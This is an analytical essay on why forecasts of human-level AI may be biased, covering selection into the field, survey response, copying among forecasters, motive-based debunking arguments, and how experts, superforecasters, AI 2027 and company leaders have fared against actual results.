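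Grace tried to separate the explanations by comparing the shapes of the groups' curves, which show what share of each group expects AI by each year. The planning fallacy should shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion. Selection should leave a group with many of the early estimates and few of the late ones. Expertise might remove the dates that insiders know to be wrong, or concentrate the forecasts in a narrow range. But she concluded that all three would produce similar curves and that all roughly fitted the data.

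The example of 100 people shows why the method fails. In one hypothetical case, 40 per cent of the optimists and 10 per cent of the rest enter the field, as before. In a second, a random group enters and the planning fallacy then cuts every member's estimate by 45 per cent. In a third, a random group enters and learns that human-level AI cannot be more than 56 years away, so only the shorter estimates remain.

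| Cause of the early dates | A quarter expect AI within | Half expect AI within | Three quarters expect AI within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 17 years | 30 years | 52 years |
| Planning fallacy | 16 years | 30 years | 44 years |
| Expertise | 17 years | 30 years | 43 years |

The three groups differ noticeably only among their most pessimistic members. In a sample of 13 AGI researchers, the most pessimistic quarter is about three people.

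AGI researchers expect human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts reasons that selection can account for at most this gap, because the other likely biases also make AGI researchers' estimates earlier. This limit holds only if expertise doesn't make their estimates later. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is and adds ten years to their estimates, selection and the other biases would have to take off 28 years to leave a gap of 18.

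Wishful thinking could also lead people to predict early dates for human-level AI, but the tests of the Maes-Garreau law found no sign that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. Portfolio reports that the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power rose from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey to 10 per cent in the December 2024 survey. Over the same period, the researchers' date for HLMI moved five years closer. Some may still have shortened their estimates because they wanted human-level AI to arrive in their lifetimes, but growing hope is unlikely to explain the change when the group was becoming more worried.

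### Following people into the field

A better test would put the same question to the same people before and after they enter the field, and to a comparison group who never do. Let *E* be the median date among people who enter and *N* the median among those who don't. The later gap then splits into two parts:

*N*<sub>after</sub> − *E*<sub>after</sub> = (*N*<sub>before</sub> − *E*<sub>before</sub>) + [(*N*<sub>after</sub> − *N*<sub>before</sub>) − (*E*<sub>after</sub> − *E*<sub>before</sub>)]

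The gap between the two groups' forecasts before anyone started working on AGI measures selection. The rest of the final gap is the change that came with joining the field. Suppose students who will later work on AGI forecast it in 2040, and their classmates forecast it in 2052. Five years later, the first group says 2036 and the second says 2054. Selection accounts for 12 years of the final 18-year gap, and joining accounts for 6.

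Researchers would then have to explain the other six years. They could ask people at each company about rival companies' projects as well as their own, because the planning fallacy should shorten only the estimates for their own. They could also ask about events a few months away, which people with real expertise should predict more accurately.

Grace and colleagues made a limited test of this kind when they compared respondents to the 2023 survey by how long they had worked in their fields. They found no significant difference in forecasts for HLMI. If years of working on AI steadily made people more optimistic, those with more experience should have given earlier dates. But the comparison covered only 208 people, few of whom are likely to have worked on AGI directly, and researchers who became doubtful may have left the field before the survey.

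Murphy and colleagues describe a panel that answers questions every month, which is often enough to catch changes of mind when members move between universities and companies. The panel can't measure selection into the field, because its members are already experts. To measure that, researchers could compare expert forecasts with what randomly chosen people would predict if they became well informed, which is the benchmark AI Impacts has in mind when it calls expert forecasts too optimistic. They could choose people at random, pay them to study AI for several months and then ask when they expect human-level AI. Nobody seems to have tried this.

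### Who volunteers a forecast

Not everyone in the field publishes a forecast, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why people with early dates are more likely to do so. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to discuss its effects on society than someone who expects it in a century. People also prefer to say things that they think others don't already believe. AI Impacts notes that Google finds more pages with the phrase "homeopathy works" than with "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe in homeopathy. This preference should make people more likely to publish very late forecasts as well as very early ones.

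Forecasts of late dates can also go unrecorded. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will include it in their books. The others will leave it out, probably without saying when they expect it, so nobody will record their views as forecasts.

Surveys can help measure the effect, because people can answer them anonymously, with little effort, and without having anything surprising to say. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares seven surveys with statements that similar people had volunteered. The median predicted date was later in the survey than in the volunteered statements by 11 years for AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed, 7 years for participants at a 2009 conference on AGI, and 23 years for a group outside AI. But it was 2 years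 earlier for the AGI researchers whom Kruel interviewed, and the other three surveys showed no clear difference.

AI Impacts concludes that volunteered statements are probably too early by somewhat less than a decade, but the gap may be larger. A survey usually asks for the year in which a person thinks human-level AI becomes more likely than not. Someone who volunteers that "we will have AI by 2060" may be discussing 2060 for another reason and would have agreed to 2040 too. The recorded date is then later than the one they would give in a survey, so the statement understates their optimism.

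### Who answers surveys

Surveys have their own filter, because most researchers ignore them. The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys was 21 per cent in 2016, 17 per cent in 2022, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024. Since the combined forecast is a plain average of individual curves, we can work out how much the missing answers could matter. If a share *r* of the people invited respond, the forecast for everyone invited is

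*F*(*t*) = *r* × *F*<sub>respondents</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *r*) × *F*<sub>others</sub>(*t*)

In 2023 the 15 per cent of researchers who responded gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047. If the other 85 per cent would have said 30 per cent, the figure for the whole group would be 33 per cent (0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30). The survey represents the whole group only to the extent that the people who didn't answer think like those who did.

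To make that assumption safer, Grace and colleagues paid each participant $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which far more people responded when offered money. They also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, argued that if people take part for the money, their opinions should have less effect on whether they respond, though academics and junior staff may be more likely to do so.

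Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person invited. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, academics and less-cited researchers were also more willing to reply. But in the 2023 survey the number of citations had no significant effect on forecasts for HLMI, so having fewer highly cited researchers probably didn't change the combined date much. Researchers in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for this underrepresentation would bring the combined date a little closer.

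These checks cover only traits the researchers could look up. Opinions about AI are harder to check, and several critics think those opinions affected who took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build HLMI. Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer such emails from strangers. She suspected that those who answered were more junior or "keen to have their voices heard". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't say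 how it would happen.

Most of these complaints concern the questions about extinction. They matter for dates too, because a researcher who objects to assuming that HLMI will ever exist would probably put it far in the future. If many people reacted as Dietterich did, the survey's date is too early. Few probably did, since only 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 3 per cent of the roughly 15,700 who didn't respond. But others may have declined without opening it, judging it by the earlier AI Impacts surveys that the invitation linked to.

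Enthusiasts are also unlikely to have dominated the sample, because only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But the forecasts may be less reliable for the same reason, since most came from people who hadn't given the question much thought.

Surveys of this kind can miss sceptics, who may decline to take part. When Müller and Bostrom invited Hubert Dreyfus to answer their questionnaire, he called it biased and "a waste of time". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to reply. Three did, and all of them expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their groups. Their replies give no support to the suspicion that most non-respondents expect later dates, but three replies out of 28 cannot rule it out, especially as people who agreed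 with Dreyfus had good reason to refuse again. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 3.9 per cent of respondents thought that nobody could build AGI, according to Playtech. The figure may be low because few researchers hold that view or because those who do tend not to answer surveys about AGI.

Surveys that advertise their subject are more prone to selection bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 experts with an estimated response rate of 10 per cent, acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

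Changes in who responds can hardly explain the large shift in the AI Impacts forecasts. The response rate fell by four percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, and by only two points between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved thirteen years earlier.

### Which forecasts people publish and remember

People who collect forecasts can easily record them unevenly. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors kept only the "within 70 years" answers, so the 70-year figure came from the question and would have been much the same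 whatever the group as a whole believed. AI Impacts has since tried to remove such entries.

People also remember some forecasters better than others. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares Michie's 1972 poll with ten surveys made since 2005, and finds that the poll's median forecast of fifty years is the third longest of the eleven. Researchers in the early 1970s seem to have been no more optimistic than their successors. Yet people who write about the period usually quote Simon and Minsky, and seldom the 63 computer scientists who answered the poll. This is probably a large part of why people believe that experts have always put human-level AI twenty years away.

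The first three filters can build on one another. Suppose the earlier example has 1,000 people instead of 100, with ten at each estimate, and they enter the field at the same rates as before. Among the entrants, 20 per cent of those who expect human-level AI within 20 years publish a forecast, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Journalists then report half of the forecasts of ten years or less and a quarter of the rest.

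| Stage | People | Median wait | Share who expect AI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 54 years | 16% |
| Enter the field | 208 | 30 years | 31% |
| Publish a forecast | 27 | 22 years | 47% |
| Appear in the news | 8 | 18 years | 55% |

The rates in this example are invented, but they make volunteered forecasts eight years earlier than the field's median, close to the gap AI Impacts estimated from real data. A newspaper reader would see mostly experts who expect human-level AI within 20 years, although five in six equally informed people do not expect it that soon.

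### Whom a community listens to

People who follow AI closely get their forecasts from writers they trust, who also read one another, rather than from a random sample of experts. Everybody in one circle may have read the AI Futures Project, while everybody in another may have read Gary Marcus, and each circle will think that informed opinion is on its side.

Copying makes this worse, because many voices can then carry little more information than a few. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, and the forecasters are equally accurate, their average is as informative as that of

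*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth barely 2.

Forecasters who rely on the same evidence make correlated errors, even if they don't copy each other's dates. Scott Alexander's AGI dates on Astral Codex Ten rest partly on METR's graph of time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also used in its first model. Alexander worked with that group on *AI 2027* and says it has done some of the best work on how fast AI could improve itself. If METR's trend is misleading, all of them will be misled. A reader who counts METR, the AI Futures Project and Alexander as three separate reasons to expect AGI soon is counting the same graph more than once.

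Alexander also leaves some probability for very late dates because intelligent people he disagrees with expect them. This is sensible for any one forecaster, but it reduces what we can learn from a group. If twenty forecasters each move their dates halfway towards the group's average, the spread of their dates halves, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. An outsider could easily take their closer agreement as a sign that they know more.

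Some published forecasts look closer together than their methods would lead us to expect. Grace and colleagues list the medians from a review by Epoch AI. Those calculated from explicit models ranged from 2052 to later than 3000, while those based on personal judgement ranged only from 2039 to 2060. Two of the people who used judgement, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, worked at Open Philanthropy at the time. The second range may be narrower because the forecasters copied one another or, as Grace and colleagues suggest, because they had paid more attention to recent progress in machine learning.

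Published researchers show less sign of copying. Their individual forecasts for HLMI varied enormously in 2023, yet 44 per cent of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about its timing. Many of them must have known little about what other researchers thought, and people can't copy forecasts they don't know about. Copying is a more serious worry for the small groups that forecast the earliest dates, because their members read one another's work closely.

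One remedy is to collect forecasts before people can compare them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts anonymously rated the risks from AI over three rounds and saw their colleagues' reasoning between rounds. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree with famous people. But experts who have read the same arguments may start to share the same mistakes, so the first-round answers better show how much they agree independently.

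### Whether sceptics are too late

If optimists are more likely to enter the field, the people who stay out must be more pessimistic than average. In the example with 100 people, the 79 or so who don't enter have a median of about 60 years. That is 6 years later than the median for everyone, whereas the entrants' median is 24 years earlier. The errors differ in size because the averages of the two groups have to balance:

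entrants × years too early = non-entrants × years too late

The entrants' average is 16.6 years too early. The non-entrants' average is 4.4 years too late, a smaller error because there are nearly four times as many non-entrants. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning to conclude that most of the bias should be in the smaller group.

This applies to outsiders as a whole, but not to the sceptics the public hears from. An outsider who publishes a forecast that human-level AI is 200 years away has also passed through the later filters, because a very late date can be as surprising as a very early one. The six "others" in the AI Impacts data, whose median was 2101, had all chosen to make a public statement, so their date is no more reliable than the AGI researchers' 2033.

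Superforecasters are a more useful comparison, because nobody became one by believing that human-level AI was near. Yet they expect AGI slightly earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if optimism about AI had strongly influenced who became an expert. The superforecasters may have relied on the experts' published work, which would bring the two medians closer together. Even so, their answers suggest that selection hasn't made the experts' median decades too early. The case for a large selection effect is much stronger for the AGI researchers and small groups who expect human-level AI before 2030.

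Selection may even make the forecasts in surveys of published researchers slightly too late. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. A researcher who becomes convinced that AGI is near may leave a university for one of these companies and drop out of the survey. Suppose the missing researchers make up a tenth of the field and would put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90 per cent, while everyone else says 50 per cent. Including them would raise the combined figure only to 54 per cent. But if they expect HLMI sooner because they have seen unreleased systems, an average that counts everyone equally would give too little weight to evidence the others lack.

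## Do suspect motives make the forecasts unreliable?

Many of the people who expect human-level AI soonest would profit if others believed them, and some joined the field because they already expected it. That doesn't show they are wrong, but if they would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, their forecasts aren't evidence. One way to check is to compare past AI forecasts with what happened.

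### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel are usually credited with naming it in a 1934 logic textbook. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring, and the dream doesn't affect that evidence.

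Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) comes close to the fallacy. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted that AI "employees" with their own memories, roles and passwords would be working inside large companies within a year. On the anniversary, the article called this "dead wrong" based on what had happened since. But it then argued from the executives' financial incentives that they are "desperate PR men" who do not speak in good faith. The failed prediction is a reason to trust Clinton's judgement less, but it doesn't show bad faith, since sincere people also make bad predictions. We also can't tell from the incentive whether his next prediction will fail.

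Motives matter least when a forecaster gives an argument that others can check. If an executive cites METR's time horizons, anyone can look at the measurements, and the executive's shares don't affect them. But if he says an unreleased model changed his mind, listeners have only his word for it, so they need to know how much they can trust him.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers have developed a more careful version of the suspicion, mostly in debates about whether evolution undermines our moral beliefs. Guy Kahane set out its form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Applied to a company head who expects human-level AI soon, it goes like this:

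1. He believes it because he gains from believing it.
2. What he gains has no connection with whether human-level AI is near.
3. His belief is therefore unjustified.

The conclusion is about his justification, not about whether human-level AI is near. Richard Joyce illustrates the difference in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you discover that somebody slipped you the pill, you should stop trusting your belief. But you have learned nothing about the battle, so you would have to look up who won rather than conclude that Napoleon lost.

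People can be in this position even if they have thought hard about their reasons. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his day mostly accepted a distinction about meaning that people who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected, though both groups knew the arguments. He found it disturbing that he would probably have held the opposite view if he had gone to Harvard. A researcher at an AI company who expects AGI in three years, but would have said fifteen if she had stayed at a university, has the same problem, even if she is sincere and has arguments for her forecast.

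The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the gains have no connection with the facts. Company heads see unreleased systems, and they can raise money more easily when those systems are improving. An executive who promises too much too soon may also lose investors' trust. So the facts probably have some influence on what executives say, and we need to ask how much. The same goes for a critic who earns a living from scepticism about AI.

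### How much a suspect statement is worth

We can measure a statement's weight as evidence by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the statement would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. After hearing the statement, a listener should have

odds after = odds before × *P*(statement, if the claim is true) / *P*(statement, if the claim is false)

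The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An executive would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if it will arrive by then and 0.80 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so hearing "soon" from the executive raises the listener's odds to 0.30 and the chance to 23 per cent. A panel of forecasters would say "soon" with probability 0.70 if it will arrive by then and 0.20 if it won't. The ratio is then 3.5, so hearing "soon" from the panel instead raises the chance from 20 to 47 per cent.

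| Speaker | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Chance after "soon" | Chance after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
| Panel | 3.5 | 47% | 9% |

If the listener mistook the executive for a neutral expert, raised her estimate to 47 per cent, and then learned about his shares, she should lower it to 23 per cent. She has no reason to go below her original 20 per cent, because learning about the shares weakens his statement as evidence for a near date but doesn't provide evidence for a late one. The only exception would be an executive who was *more* likely to say "soon" when human-level AI was far off, perhaps because companies boast most when their research is going badly. If we swap his two probabilities, hearing "soon" lowers her estimate from 20 to 17 per cent, which is still a small change.

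When the executive says "not soon", by contrast, the chance drops from 20 to 6 per cent. He would rarely say it, so the listener learns a lot when he does.

Many weak statements can add up to stronger evidence. If ten executives spoke independently, each with a ratio of 1.19, they would together raise the chance to 58 per cent, more than the panel does. But people who share an incentive are likely to be wrong together, so ten of their statements may be little better as evidence than one.

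The value of the executive's forecast depends on the probability that he would say "soon" when it is false. If that probability is 0.50, his forecast would raise the chance that human-level AI is coming soon to 32 per cent. At 0.80 the forecast would be nearly useless, and at 0.95 it would not change the chance at all. Someone who dismisses executives because of their motives is guessing this probability.

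### When an outsider makes the same claim

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which largely confirmed what the AI companies had been saying for months. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had itself published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, an outside expert, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

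It makes sense to give METR more weight than Anthropic if METR was less likely to report an acceleration that wasn't there. But METR was not completely independent. e15's *Šéf Anthropicu volal po zbrzdění vývoje AI*, a Czech article based on Associated Press reporting, says that as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it invited METR to examine the company's internal data and interview its staff. METR's estimate applies to "clearly defined tasks". Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it found nothing likely to stop the acceleration. METR is still more credible than Anthropic on this point because it had much less to gain from that conclusion.

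On his blog, Mowshowitz asks those who revised their forecasts only in November, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" His question rests on a good mathematical point, which is that if you can predict how a report will change your mind, you should change it before you read the report. If you are 90 per cent sure that the report will move your estimate to 47 per cent, and otherwise expect it to move your estimate to 9 per cent, your estimate should already be about 43 per cent (0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 9).

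But this criticism applies only to people who expected METR to confirm what the companies said. Greenblatt and METR's team did not expect this, and if they had good reasons, they were right to be surprised and to revise their views. Their surprise also shows that people can be too skeptical of a source with a stake in the answer. Anthropic's published figure on this question was closer to METR's eventual estimate than Greenblatt's was.

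### Panels and superforecasters

Over the past eighteen months, forecasters with nothing to gain have not had the best record, which suggests that motives are not the main source of error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, because they expected much slower progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd judges that they were only slightly so.

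The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast that AI would score 14 per cent on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reports that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent on one set of problems. Todd gives 53 per cent for the end of 2025, so the two sources may be using different sets. Both scores are more than twice the forecast.

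Forecasts of other measures were also too low. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

The largest error may be about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians could take years to check it, but if it is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd, who was on the institute's panel, had given such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of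 the few people who had predicted such progress, in a forecast that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his own mistakes to how he read the trends, not to motives. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, an equivalent rise from 10 per cent would take it to 20 per cent, but he had been expecting something closer to 12.

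Superforecasters may have had a further reason to be cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, in which individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Someone who learns from such questions that dramatic change is rare will do badly in a field that is changing fast. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate in that tournament, and both were far more accurate than the educated public.

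Todd has a stake in this comparison. He argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and his review defends that article against the charge that it repeated company hype. More importantly, the questions all cover one period of fast progress, so a cautious forecaster was bound to get most of them wrong. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same people would have looked wise. The record shows that disinterested forecasters can be badly wrong, but it is too short to establish that they usually underestimate progress.

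### Forecasters who already expected AI soon

A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, collected forecasts for 2025 from people a critic might well distrust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some experience of AI. They found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If this general outlook had distorted their forecasts for 2025, those forecasts should have been much too high.

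| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
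| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Their forecasts were too high for one benchmark, too low for two, and nearly exact for the others. They underestimated revenue by almost half, the opposite of what we would expect from people who exaggerate AI's commercial prospects. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth rates many of them used would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because they were so worried about it themselves.

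They also did better on FrontierMath than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panellists' forecasts. AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40 per cent for the end of 2025. So on this question, a group skewed towards believers by selection was more accurate than one chosen to represent expert opinion. This is only one question, but it shows why a forecaster's track record is a better guide than their general views.

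### How AI 2027 has done

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have the most detailed record, because they made so many predictions that could be proved wrong. Their leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a five-year forecast in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*.

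Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based their scenario, *AI 2027*, on extrapolated trends, war games, expert advice and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They said they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending the scenario.

In February 2026 they graded the first year. For each measure they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, so that 1 means exactly on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 0.65, and the group raised this to "more like 75%" in July. If the pace is *m*, then an event that the scenario placed *w* months after publication should take

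*w* / *m*

months. The scenario has AI take over coding about 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65 that would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing to slow, and after allowing for that it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual predictions varied widely around the overall figure. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The overall figure also depends on the method. The group first averaged the predictions within each category, because seven of the fifteen were about computing. Without that step, the mean pace is 0.75 and the median 0.84. The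 pace for time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the group's model.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. It called its forecast of public interest in AI its biggest error. It had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. And it had expected leading companies to be better protected against intruders than they are.

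The speed-up of AI research by AI is the measure that matters most to the scenario in *AI 2027*, and it had been one of the furthest behind schedule. In November it moved ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate is right. It went from one of the worst results to one of the best in three months, but METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, so it could move back again.

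We should expect a grade somewhat below 1 even if the group's beliefs were well founded, because its members' median dates were later than the scenario's. The group graded its own work, but it published the calculations in a spreadsheet, and its members' forecasts have changed with the evidence. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after coding systems improved faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The year before, he had moved it to a later date. The debunking argument applies to people who would say "soon" whatever happened, so it doesn't fit people who revise their forecasts like this.

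### Company leaders

The best-known predictions by company leaders look much worse. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, counts this as a miss. It had settled five predictions by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. In the other misses, Elon Musk claimed that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

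Five predictions are too few to calculate a success rate, and prominent predictions are probably bolder than most. Some are also too vague to grade with confidence. The AI Futures Project forecast that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025 and later judged that forecast fairly accurate. A generous judge could say that such agents had joined the workforce. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of forecasts, rates Musk's claim "mostly false" rather than false, because AI is much better at some things than at others.

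A list like this is also bound to make forecasters look too optimistic. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 is correct whether AI does it in 2025 or two years earlier. It can be wrong only by giving a date that is too early. To detect forecasters who are too cautious, the list would have to include predictions that AI will *not* do something by a certain date, or numerical forecasts that can miss in either direction.

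Marking predictions only as true or false also treats a short delay like a long one. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That prediction was false, but if OpenAI's solution of September 2026 is correct, he was about nine months too early, while the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey was almost three decades too late.

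Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, even though so many of their famous predictions failed. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. If he is right, their forecasts are biased but still informative, like a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high, which is useful once you know about the error. The debunking argument works only if their forecasts are uninformative, like a thermometer stuck at thirty degrees.

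Nobody has tested the rule over longer periods. If we multiplied Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, between about 2028 and 2035. That forecast is much less confident than his, but it gives us little reason to ignore him.

Company leaders have also admitted mistakes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that in May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear. In August he said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. But he was talking about how slowly businesses and customers change their habits, and he still called the technology incredible. His remarks are evidence about the economic effects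 of AI, and only weak evidence about when it will reach human level. They therefore shouldn't lower our estimate nearly as much as an executive saying "not soon" would under the invented numbers from earlier.

The Decoder comments that the two men softened their predictions "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". That may be why they did it, since new shareholders may not like to hear that a company will destroy half of all office jobs. But critics had also attributed the original, alarming predictions to the need to attract investors. If a wish for money can explain alarming and reassuring forecasts equally well, knowing about it doesn't help us predict which kind an executive will make or tell which is true.

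### Accuracy on benchmarks and the date of human-level AI

People who forecast benchmarks well may not be good at forecasting the date of human-level AI. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's dates.

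Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expect human-level AI at very different times. Erdil has publicly argued that it will take several decades, although he runs an AI company. Epoch AI says their crucial disagreement is over how much progress on benchmarks reveals about progress towards human-level AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much from the benchmarks. RE-Bench is supposed to measure skill at AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback. Real researchers work on several things at once, in programs with millions of lines of code. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so five accurate forecasts shouldn't be counted as independent successes. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more *impressive* as fast as people with short timelines predict, but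 more *useful* only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

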